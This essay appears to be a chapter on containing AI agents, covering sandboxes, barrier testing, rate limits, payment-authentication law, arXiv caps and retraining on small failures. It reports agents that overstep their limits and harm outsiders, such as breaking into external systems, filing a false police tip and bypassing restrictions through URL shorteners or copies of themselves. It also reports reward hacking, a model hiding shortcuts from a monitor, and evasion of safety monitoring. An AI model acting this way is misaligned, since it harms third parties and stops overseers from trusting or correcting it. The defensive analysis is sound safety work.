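Undoing an action can itself go wrong. If the shop restores its whole database from a week-old snapshot, it recovers the 4,000 deleted customer records but loses a week of orders, so staff have to copy back only the missing records. Other systems may also have reacted to the deletion. If the mailing system unsubscribed all 4,000 customers, restoring the database won't subscribe them again. The longer a mistake stands, the more of these effects someone has to trace, so even a fully reversible action gets harder to reverse.

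An agent can't undo many of its actions on other people's websites, because its owner doesn't control those sites. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026.

### Why Anthropic disconnected its evaluations

Anthropic's October 2026 report also describes a fourth kind of unintended action, besides the wrongly submitted forms, the bypassed restrictions and the URL shorteners. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considered all four kinds much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

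Small harms can escape notice. In the best-known case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little police time, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The police objected more to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, which they called "unacceptable".

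*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes another case, in which agents used the real US State Department site after practice versions failed to load, and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. This account is less certain because it comes from a small news site and Anthropic has declined to name the organisations involved.

Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut-off will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The anonymous blogger claudenews, summarising an article in The Verge in *Anthropic finally admitted the obvious* (2026), writes that Anthropic said it couldn't yet trust its security and monitoring to catch this behaviour reliably. The blogger calls the cut-off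 a workaround for that deeper problem.

The network block is a workaround, but there were good reasons to prefer it to better detection. Many web tests require an agent to fill in forms, so a monitor has to work out whether a particular form on a particular site belongs to the test, and the practice site and the real one may look identical by design. The block stops the false tip, the visa form and whatever else a later agent might have tried, without having to judge whether a form is part of the test.

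By then Anthropic already had a new live classifier, deployed in August, that blocks an action when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic describes it as detecting access that shouldn't exist, so it doesn't seem to cover an agent that was allowed on the internet and then misused a form.

When an agent files a false police tip during a test, it also harms the police, who had no part in the test, and Anthropic can only apologise. If the agent deletes an Anthropic employee's branch, the harm stays within the company, which can restore the branch. No customers are waiting for the result of an evaluation, so a company can accept less useful evaluations more easily than it could cut off its paying users.

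Anthropic's August guidance for cybersecurity evaluations made isolation the default but allowed tests that need the internet if the evaluator could reliably detect and halt a run that went out of bounds. The October decision removed that exception for internal evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar change when it stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access in one earlier test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is about 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The model was running without its usual safeguards, on a task that involved breaking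 into a simulated network, so ordinary agents should take such actions far less often. But at anything like that rate, an evaluator who leaves internet access on is knowingly accepting that incidents will happen.

### What the cut-off gives up

A sealed test shows less about how an agent behaves on the real web, because a copied site has only the faults its builder thought to include. Live sites change their layout, time out, demand logins and contain pages no test designer would have written. The October cases came to light because agents had used real sites, and a sealed test might never have produced them.

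Models may also behave differently when they think their environment is simulated. Anthropic rebuilt one of the July incidents as a simulation and ran two newer models in it, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, the model in the original incident. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. With all its internal evaluations offline, more of Anthropic's evidence will have this weakness.

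The cut-off covers evaluations, but some of the October cases came from ordinary internal use, where agents still need the web. Anthropic will presumably learn about misbehaviour on live sites from internal use and from customers, so monitoring both is more important than before. Protecting outsiders from Anthropic's tests is worth doing, but a customer's agent can still submit the wrong form.

Isolation doesn't make a failing test succeed, either. If the practice visa site fails to load in a sealed environment, the agent gets stuck and the researcher loses a result. Hardening usually turns a harm to someone else into a failed task for the owner, who has good reason to notice and fix it.

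### The connection nobody knew was open

The incidents disclosed in July 2026 are the best argument against relying on isolation. All took place in cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be sealed. The agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network and was told it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, had misunderstood each other about the connection, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says neither knew it was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same cause.

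The agents got into the systems of three organisations, and in one case reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an agent published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. These harms weren't small, but they are relevant here because of how the protection failed.

Nobody noticed the intrusions for months. Anthropic stopped the evaluations only on July 23, the day it began searching old transcripts. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected them.

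People notice an overly tight barrier within minutes because it stops someone's work. They don't complain about one that is too loose, since the agent works as well as before, or better, with more ways to finish its task. Configurations therefore tend to become looser over months of small fixes, each made because something was blocked. Kletz's fire insulation had the same problem, because a missing piece made no difference until there was a fire.

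Relying on the barrier had also weakened the other protections. Anthropic runs such evaluations without the classifiers its released models have, to measure what the model can do. It says this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Anthropic later tested the missing safeguards on the incidents and found that the cybersecurity classifiers in its model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. It also acknowledged that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration when it needed several layers of protection.

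The agent's own caution was a further layer of protection, and the instructions undermined it. An agent that has been told it has no internet access has a reason to assume that any website it reaches is part of the exercise. Anthropic at first thought this largely explained the behaviour, but has since concluded that it was only part of the cause, because the models also explained away plenty of evidence that the sites were real. The company now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Such an instruction still applies if the barrier fails, when a description of the barrier would be false and could mislead the agent.

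Agents seem to try hardest to get past barriers when the task is broken. In two of the July incidents, the agent had been unable to reach its intended target before it turned to real ones. In the January incident, the agent had first tried to abort the task and couldn't. So Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each exercise can be solved, which takes little effort and removes a common reason for agents to turn to other targets. It would also help to give agents a way to stop and report a problem.

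None of this means that isolation was the wrong choice. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been sealed as intended. In August, it reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach something outside that it wasn't supposed to. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

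Sandbox software can also have flaws. In the escape that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Testing the configuration wouldn't have prevented that, so the sandbox software itself needs to be tested against attacks.

### Testing the barrier

Safety engineers have long had a formula for equipment that fails silently, such as a relief valve that sticks shut. If a barrier fails λ times a year on average and someone tests it every T years, each failure lasts about half the interval before the next test finds it. The barrier is therefore out of action for roughly this share of the time:

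λ × T / 2

In the earlier example with 10 million actions a month, hardening prevented $45,000 of harm a month. Suppose that once a year it stops blocking harmful actions and nobody notices.

| Test interval | Share of time open | Added harm per month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 4.2% | $1,875 |
| Weekly | 1.0% | $433 |
| Daily | 0.14% | $62 |

Without any test, a failure stays open until something else reveals it. If that takes six months, as it did from the January incident to the July search, a single failure costs $270,000. A daily test at $10 would cost about $300 a month. It would save slightly more than that compared with weekly tests, and far more compared with no tests.

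A test can be as simple as a script inside the sandbox that tries to open an outside web page and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The page has to be online, or the script will fail even when the sandbox is open, and people will wrongly believe it is sealed. Running the same script outside the sandbox, where it should succeed, catches this mistake. To test a credential's limits, someone can use it to try to delete a dummy record in the live database. The attempt should fail. To test backups, someone has to restore one, since a backup that nobody has restored may be empty.

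Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the isolation, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this closely, and it should run without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. The passwords that connect the environment to the model should stay outside the environment.

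This approach is useful because a capable agent will try routes that a script's author forgot. But a clean result means little if the agent hides what it finds. A simple script won't deliberately hide its findings, so an evaluator should probably use both.

In the worked example, continuing to check every action in case the barrier is open is not worth the money. The check costs $22,000 a month and catches 83% of the harm that gets past the hardening. It would pay for itself only if the barrier were open about 48% of the time, and an overseer whose barrier is that unreliable should fix it first. The result could differ where a single failure would be catastrophic.

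Monitoring is much simpler in a sandbox that should have no outside connections except the one to the model. Any other successful connection means that something is wrong, so the monitor only has to detect such a connection, not interpret what the agent was doing or what the user meant. On the open internet, a monitor has to pick out the few harmful connections among millions of ordinary ones.

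## Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

A sandbox can't protect money that an agent needs to spend. If an online shop wants an agent to issue refunds, it has to give the agent access to the payment system, and some refunds will go to the wrong customers. But the shop can cap the number of refunds or their total value, which limits the damage from a fault without anyone reviewing individual refunds.

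### How a token bucket works

A common way to set such a limit is the token bucket. A token here is a permit for one action. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $50 and gives the agent a bucket that holds 20 tokens:

1. The bucket starts full.
2. Each refund uses up one token.
3. The system adds a token every six minutes, or 10 an hour, unless the bucket is already full.
4. If the bucket is empty, the next refund waits for a new token. Some systems refuse the action instead.

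At 9:00 one morning, the agent misreads an instruction and tries to refund 500 orders at once, for $50 each.

| Time | Refunds issued | Refunds waiting | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 20 | 480 | $1,000 |
| 10:00 | 30 | 470 | $1,500 |
| 12:00 | 50 | 450 | $2,500 |
| 17:00 | 100 | 400 | $5,000 |
| 9:00 the next day | 260 | 240 | $13,000 |

Without the limit, the shop would have paid out $25,000 almost immediately. The limit lets an employee who notices the problem at noon cancel 450 of the refunds. It also makes the employee more likely to notice, since a queue of 450 refunds is unusual.

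The size of the bucket determines how large a burst the agent can handle without delay, such as the refunds that build up over a weekend, and the refill rate determines how much it can do over days. If the bucket holds 20 refunds and refills at 10 an hour, the agent can issue at most 20 + 10t refunds in any period of t hours, so a limit of "10 an hour" allows up to 30 in a single hour.

A quota that resets at a fixed time is simpler but allows a larger burst around the reset. An agent with a quota of 240 refunds a day that resets at midnight could issue 240 just before midnight and another 240 just after.

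### What a cap guarantees

A cap puts a ceiling on the harm that an agent can do in a given period:

total harm ≤ cap × worst harm per action × number of identities

An identity is anything with its own limit, such as an account or a copy of the agent. For one agent over one day, the ceiling is 260 × $50 × 1, or $13,000. This ceiling holds even if every refund is wrong, so the shop doesn't need to know the base rate or the catch rate.

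The cap also spreads the losses from a fault over time. If the shop takes L hours to notice the fault, it loses at most (20 + 10L) × $50.

The ceiling is most useful when it is close to what the agent normally needs. If the shop issues about 60 refunds a day, a refill rate of 4 an hour would usually be enough, and would lower the worst day to 116 refunds, or $5,800. An agent that reads files might need a million reads a day, and a cap that high would hardly limit anything. Caps therefore suit actions that an agent normally takes infrequently but could repeat many times because of a fault.

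Rate limits, quotas and spending caps do almost nothing to prevent ordinary mistakes. If the agent sends one refund in 100 to the wrong customer, it makes about four such mistakes a week, and the limiter allows all of them.

### Where the guarantee breaks

If each identity has its own limit, the total limit rises with the number of identities, and a new identity may cost nothing. Four copies of the refund agent, each with its own bucket, could pay out $52,000 in a day. OpenAI's monitor has caught agents calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, so an agent may get around a per-copy limit the same way. The shop should give all the copies one shared bucket, attached to something an agent can't duplicate, such as the shop's bank account.

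A cap on the number of actions also doesn't limit the size of each one. Without the $50 maximum, a refund of $5,000 would use one token, the same as a refund of $5. The shop could instead make each refund use one token per dollar. A bucket of 1,000 tokens that gains 100 an hour would then limit the agent to $3,400 in any 24 hours, however it divided the money. The limiter can likewise count recipients instead of messages, since one email can go to 40,000 customers, and records instead of deletions.

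The third problem is that a cap delays harmless actions as well as harmful ones. If a batch of kettles is faulty, 300 customers may have a good claim on the same day, and the last would wait 28 hours. An employee could raise the cap for the day, but if employees raise it whenever the agent asks, it no longer limits what the agent can do.

### Small payments in European law

Banks face a similar choice with payments, and European law sets out when they have to check each one. The check, called strong customer authentication, requires two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which supplements the EU's second Payment Services Directive, lets providers skip the check for small payments until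 the customer reaches a limit.

The table also gives UK limits for contactless and remote payments. The law firm Linklaters describes the contactless limits, which applied until March 2026. The remote limits come from *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, a Financial Conduct Authority rule.

| | EU contactless | EU remote | Former UK contactless | UK remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | €50 | €30 | £100 | £25 |
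| Total since last authentication | €150 | €100 | £300 | £85 |
| Or number of payments since then | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The single-payment limit always applies, along with a limit on either the total spent or the number of payments. The rules work like a token bucket that refills only when the customer proves who they are, so waiting does not let a thief with a stolen card spend more.

The EU's €150 limit counts only earlier payments, so a thief could take at most €200 in contactless payments, which is €150 plus a final payment of €50. If the bank limits the number of payments instead, the thief could make five payments of €50, or €250 in total. To take more, the thief would have to steal another card, which is much harder than opening another email account, so the number of identities stays low.

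Both kinds of limit are necessary. A thief could make hundreds of €50 purchases if the law capped only single payments, and could spend the whole €150 in one purchase if it capped only the total.

### Limits that depend on measured fraud

Providers can also skip authentication for larger remote payments if they have little fraud. The less they have, the larger the payments they can exempt.

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, transfers |
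|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For cards, multiplying each amount by its fraud rate gives an average loss of 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. This is close to Deming's rule, under which inspection is worthwhile once the expected loss exceeds its cost. For a customer who values their time at €15 an hour, 20 seconds of authentication costs about 8 cents. The comparison is rough because the fraud rate includes payments that the customer authenticated, and exempt payments may be riskier.

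The provider calculates the rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). One €400 fraud therefore counts as much as forty €10 frauds, and the rate reflects rare, expensive cases. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money.

Software still checks these larger payments in real time, usually without the customer noticing. It looks for signs such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location.

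A provider that exceeds the fraud rate must tell the regulator immediately. If it stays above the rate for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until it has had one quarter at or below the rate. Auditors check the method and the reported rates at least once a year.

The shop could manage its refund agent in a similar way, raising the maximum refund from $50 to $250 once the agent had a good record. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 2,300 audited refunds with no mistakes, or 38 days' worth at 60 a day, to show that fewer than 0.13% of refunds are wrong. To show a rate below 0.01%, it would need 30,000, which would take more than 16 months.

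The shop would also have to find the mistakes itself, because a customer who receives a refund by mistake has little reason to report it, whereas victims of card fraud usually complain to their bank. Two quarters is a long time to wait after a new model arrives, so the shop should return to the $50 maximum whenever it changes the model.

### Recent changes in the UK and the EU

On 19 March 2026 the UK removed its fixed limits on contactless payments and introduced a risk-based exemption, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Firms with strong fraud controls can now choose their own limits. They must still reimburse customers for unauthorised payments, such as those made with a stolen card, according to Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm. In its guidance, the FCA says a significant rise in fraud may be a sign that a firm is using the exemption for payments it doesn't cover, and suggests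 that firms consider letting customers set their own limits (summarised in Lewis Silkin, 2026).

Letting firms choose their own limits is much safer under the reimbursement rule, because they pay for much of the fraud. Most companies that run agents have no such rule and may set their caps too high, so outsiders could rely more on a fixed cap than on one the company chooses.

The EU is replacing its payment rules more slowly. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a third directive and a new regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, noted on 2 November that neither was law yet because Parliament still had to vote. Most of the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to Clifford Chance (2026), so probably not before late 2028. Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text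 keeps multi-factor authentication and clarifies the exemptions, including those for small or low-risk payments.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen each submission. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as in September 2024, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

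The limit on active submissions partly closes the gap at the turn of the month. Someone who submits two papers on 31 October can submit only one on 1 November if the first two are still active.

arXiv had already tried to control quality in other ways, as the reporter Gault (2026) describes. It restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, and announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-written work. To enforce a ban, somebody has to judge the paper first. The endorsement rule makes new identities more expensive, which should make the cap harder to avoid.

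arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but it doesn't show that the cap failed. Submissions had been growing by about 2.8% a month for two years, and at that pace October would have reached about 41,500. The remaining 600 or so could be due to chance or to October being a busier month.

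arXiv's monthly submissions could easily rise even if its cap of two papers per person worked. The cap removes only a person's third and later papers each month. If those made up 2% of September's submissions, the cap would have removed about 800, fewer than the 1,150 that a month of normal growth adds. arXiv also doesn't limit the number of submitters, and 21,076 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach 42,152 submissions.

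The total is also the wrong measure for arXiv's purpose. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors submitted many low-quality papers and took up too much of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. To judge the cap, arXiv would need to compare figures from before and after October for waiting times, rejections, support tickets and the number of people who submit three or more papers.

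Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's submission limit mostly misses the people causing the problem. arXiv counts only the person who submits a paper, so paper mills, which are businesses that mass-produce papers, can avoid the limit by rotating submitters. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large research collaborations to do the same. The limit does affect a lab with three papers ready after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, which Avasthi thinks will discourage people from taking a chance on unusual work.

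Counting a paper against every author's limit would make rotation harder, but one prolific co-author who exceeds the limit could then get the paper rejected for everyone else. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, study this problem at AI conferences and propose a way to choose which papers to reject. They find their method fairer than existing ones, including the one that the computer-vision conference CVPR used in 2025.

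Avasthi would prefer arXiv to screen papers with AI and to handle papers faster if they link to their data and code. That would burden honest heavy users less, though any screener will flag some good papers and miss some bad ones, and paper mills will learn what passes. arXiv could also borrow from the payment rules and give a higher limit to people whose recent papers have met its standards. Moderators already decide whether papers meet those standards, so using a record of their decisions would take little extra work.

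arXiv's separate limits on automated downloads have caught honest users as well. In May 2026 Montgomery (2026), of the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics centre, asked arXiv for a higher limit because its throttling had suspended the software that collects papers for the institute.

### Crawlers and bug reports

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has a problem with the sheer volume of automated traffic. In April 2025 it said that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers, programs that were collecting material for AI models. Crawlers made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. Human readers tend to open popular pages, which nearby servers keep copies of.

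Checking each request would achieve little because any one request is harmless and may look just like a reader's. A limit on volume suits this harm better, but a crawler can spread its requests across thousands of network addresses. Wikimedia could count a request for an obscure page more heavily toward the limit than one for a popular page, because obscure pages cost more to serve. Wikimedia also offers bulk copies of its text, including a version released in 2025 for AI developers, which give developers less reason to crawl millions of pages.

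Bug reports are different because even one bad report wastes someone's time. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws in the program. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were low-quality AI output and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. He wrote that each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour or more. At three people and half an hour each, the team spent about 30 person-hours for every real flaw.

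Judging each report had exhausted the team. A cap per account wouldn't have helped much, because new accounts are free and someone with only one bad report to send would stay under any limit. The project instead removed the incentive by ending payment for reports at the end of January 2026.

When AI lets people write a report with almost no effort, even a tiny chance of a reward makes sending one worthwhile. Removing the reward gives people less reason to send guesses, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look at curl. The project could keep the reward and discourage guesses by requiring a deposit that it returns for every honest report, though this would put off people who can't easily pay. As AI gets better at finding real flaws, the number of reports becomes a worse sign of their quality, which is another reason not to rely on a cap.

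### Limits on what an agent can spend or send

Agent software often includes its own caps. For instance, Claude Code can stop an unattended run after a set number of turns or amount of model spending, and auto mode's limit on denials works similarly. A cap on model spending protects the owner from a large bill, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with other people's money. An agent could issue thousands of dollars in refunds while using a few cents' worth of computing.

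The owner therefore needs separate caps for refunds, messages and calls to outside services, each measured in units that closely track the harm. The system that carries out the actions should enforce the caps, since an agent that is only told to issue no more than 100 refunds a day may lose count. Agents also look for other routes when a limit blocks their task, as Claude did with URL shorteners, so a refund cap should also cover store credit and discount codes.

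A cap can also cause harm by stopping an agent halfway. Suppose an agent has to move 500 customer records from one system to another and runs out of tokens after 200. The records are now split between the two systems, and staff may not know which copy is current. The limiter can avoid this by reserving tokens for the whole job before it starts. If the bucket doesn't hold enough, the agent leaves all the records where they are and asks someone to approve the job.

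## Retraining the model on its small failures

A cap limits the harm a fault can do while it lasts, but doesn't remove it. The developer can try to remove the fault by retraining the model on its mistakes, which improves every copy of the agent at once. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that this kind of correction is enough as long as no small group of decisions matters much.

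### The low-stakes argument

Christiano compares the model with an aligned one, which would make good decisions throughout. The shortfall is the difference between their results, and it depends on three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one decision can cost, provided the model behaves well afterwards.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions. The developer can train on the result of one decision in time for the decision k steps later.
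- T is the number of decisions the model makes.

The argument concludes that the total shortfall stays within order ρk√T:

total shortfall ≤ C × ρ × k × √T

C is a constant that doesn't depend on T. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Suppose the developer can score any decision perfectly, by how well things would turn out if the model made that decision and behaved well from then on.
2. At each step, a mistake costs the difference between the aligned model's score and the actual model's score. Each score already assumes good behaviour afterwards, so these differences add up to exactly the total shortfall.
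3. After each decision, the developer adjusts the model slightly towards decisions that score better. This is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Under certain conditions, a textbook result limits the sum of the differences to order √T.

The square root comes from a tradeoff in the size of the adjustments. Larger adjustments correct the model's initial faults sooner, but because each one responds to a single decision, they also make the model overcorrect for the latest decision. If η is the size of an adjustment, the harm from the initial faults is proportional to 1/η and the harm from overcorrecting is proportional to η × T. Their sum is lowest when η is proportional to 1/√T, and both harms then grow with √T.

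Four times as many decisions therefore double the limit on the total shortfall and halve the limit on the average.

The limit depends heavily on the unit of T. If an agent takes 10 million actions a month and retraining takes a month, k is 10 million when T counts single actions. With C set to 1, the limit would then exceed the worst possible loss, ρ × T, for the first 10 million months. Treating a month's work as one decision is more useful. Then k is 1, and ρ is the most that a month's work can cost, say $100,000 with sandboxes and caps in place.

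| Months | Limit on total shortfall | Limit on monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 16 | $400,000 | $25,000 |
| 64 | $800,000 | $12,500 |

The figures in the table are worst cases, and a real model may improve much faster. Halving the cap would halve every figure and lower the average as much as waiting four times as long. So hardening still helps a developer who relies on retraining.

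The developer doesn't have to predict what work users will bring next. When the work changes, the model may do badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it. This approach assumes that the developer can tolerate the mistakes the model makes in the meantime.

### Gaps in the argument

The textbook result requires the model's error to be convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl), so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error doesn't have this shape, so training can settle at a higher point. Christiano replies that the same difficulty would hold back an aligned model, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. His argument is a reason to expect something like the √T limit in practice, but not a proof.

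The scores aren't perfect either. Some decisions take years to show their full effects, so someone has to score them early and may score them wrongly. Anthropic's classifier, for example, classified "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the change's history. A reviewer who made the same mistake would score the overwriting as good work, and the next model would do it more often. If the scores are wrong for a fixed share of decisions, the harm from those decisions can grow in proportion to T, and further training won't lower its average.

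The developer needs time to collect new data, so the argument also assumes that the model can't quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources.

### Faulty training environments

Developers now train agents largely in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scores. A faulty environment gives high scores for the wrong behavior. For example, a model that can edit the tests used to score a coding task can pass them without solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

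Anthropic says such faults contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026, the company noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

By spring Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them, and it found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. That led to the April freeze, which lasted about a month. Some faulty environments still stayed in training too long because reviewers had wrongly dismissed the flags on them.

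Wrongly dismissing a problem can do more damage in training than in a log review, where it might leave one deleted branch unrestored. A training environment may score thousands of attempts, and the behavior it reinforces carries over to every copy of the finished model.

To see how bad this could get, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. It then tested the model in simulations where another AI model produced the results of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model did not go as far before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

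The trained model behaved well on tasks with no obvious grader, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. But all the environments in the experiment were exploitable, a much larger share than in a normal training run. Anthropic also doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

In an experiment on artificial tasks, training a model to cheat where the harm was minor raised its rate of successful cheating where the harm was serious from 28% to 78%. If cheating spreads this way, it is a problem for the low-stakes argument, which depends on ρ staying small while training continues.

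### Google's accidental penalty

A model can also learn to hide a fault instead of losing it. This happened in a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

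If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model took a quarter more shortcuts, but a developer who read only its reasoning would have found about a tenth fewer. Counting suspicious words would have suggested an even larger drop. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

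### Using a detector to train the model

Any detector can cause this problem if the developer uses it to score training, because the model can improve its score either by avoiding harm or by avoiding detection. Suppose a shortcut earns g extra points. The detector flags a share d of shortcuts and a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs P points. On average, a shortcut then scores worse than honest work only if

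P > g / (d − f)

The table assumes that a shortcut earns one extra point and that the detector flags 1% of honest attempts.

| Share of this kind of shortcut caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 5.3 points |
| 2% | 100 points |
| 1% or less | No penalty is enough |

With a penalty of two points, training discourages the shortcuts in the first row and encourages those in the second. After enough training, most of the remaining shortcuts will be ones the detector tends to miss. The detector will then catch a smaller share of shortcuts than was measured before training, and so will any live check or log review that uses it.

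Penalties can still work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tried them on a small model, Qwen3-4B, in one task where the model could overwrite the tests and another that partly rewarded flattery. It also tried inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default. The best methods matched the performance of a model trained without the loopholes, with no significant increase in cheating. The study also found that imperfect monitors cause difficulties. A larger model may be better at finding what a monitor misses.

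OpenAI reports that several advanced models reasoned explicitly about their graders during training, without special prompting. It calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, and counts a monitor in deployment as a grader.

It is safer to use the detector to find faulty environments and then repair them. A repair reduces g to zero, so the model gains nothing from the shortcut and has no reason to hide it. Anthropic did this in February when it went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments. It has since put a live classifier into its riskier training environments, modified so that the model doesn't gain from evading it.

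A developer who trains a model against a detector should keep a second detector out of training. If the first then flags 60% fewer harmful actions and the second flags as many as before, the model has probably learned to evade the first.

### How far harmful actions have fallen

Anthropic published its test results for Mythos Preview in a document called a system card. In one test, the agent is partway through a difficult job, short of time and unable to ask for help. It fails if it does something destructive, or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe way to continue. Without the second condition, a model could pass by refusing to work.

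The table also includes results from two summaries of the card, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* and *Reward Hacking*. The replays in the second row start from real coding sessions, cut off just before a model did something destructive.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated job, either kind of failure | 25.0% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Replayed sessions, destructive action | – | 40–48% | 18–25% |
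| Impossible coding tasks, cheating | – | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | – | 37.5% | 20.0% |

In the simulated job, total failures fell about thirtyfold in two steps, and only 0.3% of Mythos Preview's runs were destructive. In the replays, failures fell by only about half, though the size of the drop depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic replayed. The replays are harder because they start at the exact points where models went wrong. Neither figure is a base rate for ordinary work, where most actions don't tempt the model in this way.

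Training probably accounts for some of the improvement. The most severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, before the most effective changes to its training. One of those versions was asked to end a single evaluation and ended everyone's, despite specific warnings to be careful. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, so small harms have persisted longer than severe ones. More capable models may also make fewer honest mistakes for reasons unrelated to this training.

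Progress hasn't been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, rates it slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and says it still sometimes acts destructively to reach a user's goal. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of the UK AI Security Institute's test runs.

Mythos 5's successors did better in the simulated version of the July incident, though they still took severely harmful actions in some runs. Anthropic found no single cause for the model's tendency to explain away evidence that its targets were real. But adding more alignment training reduced that tendency on a separate test, which may account for some of the improvement.

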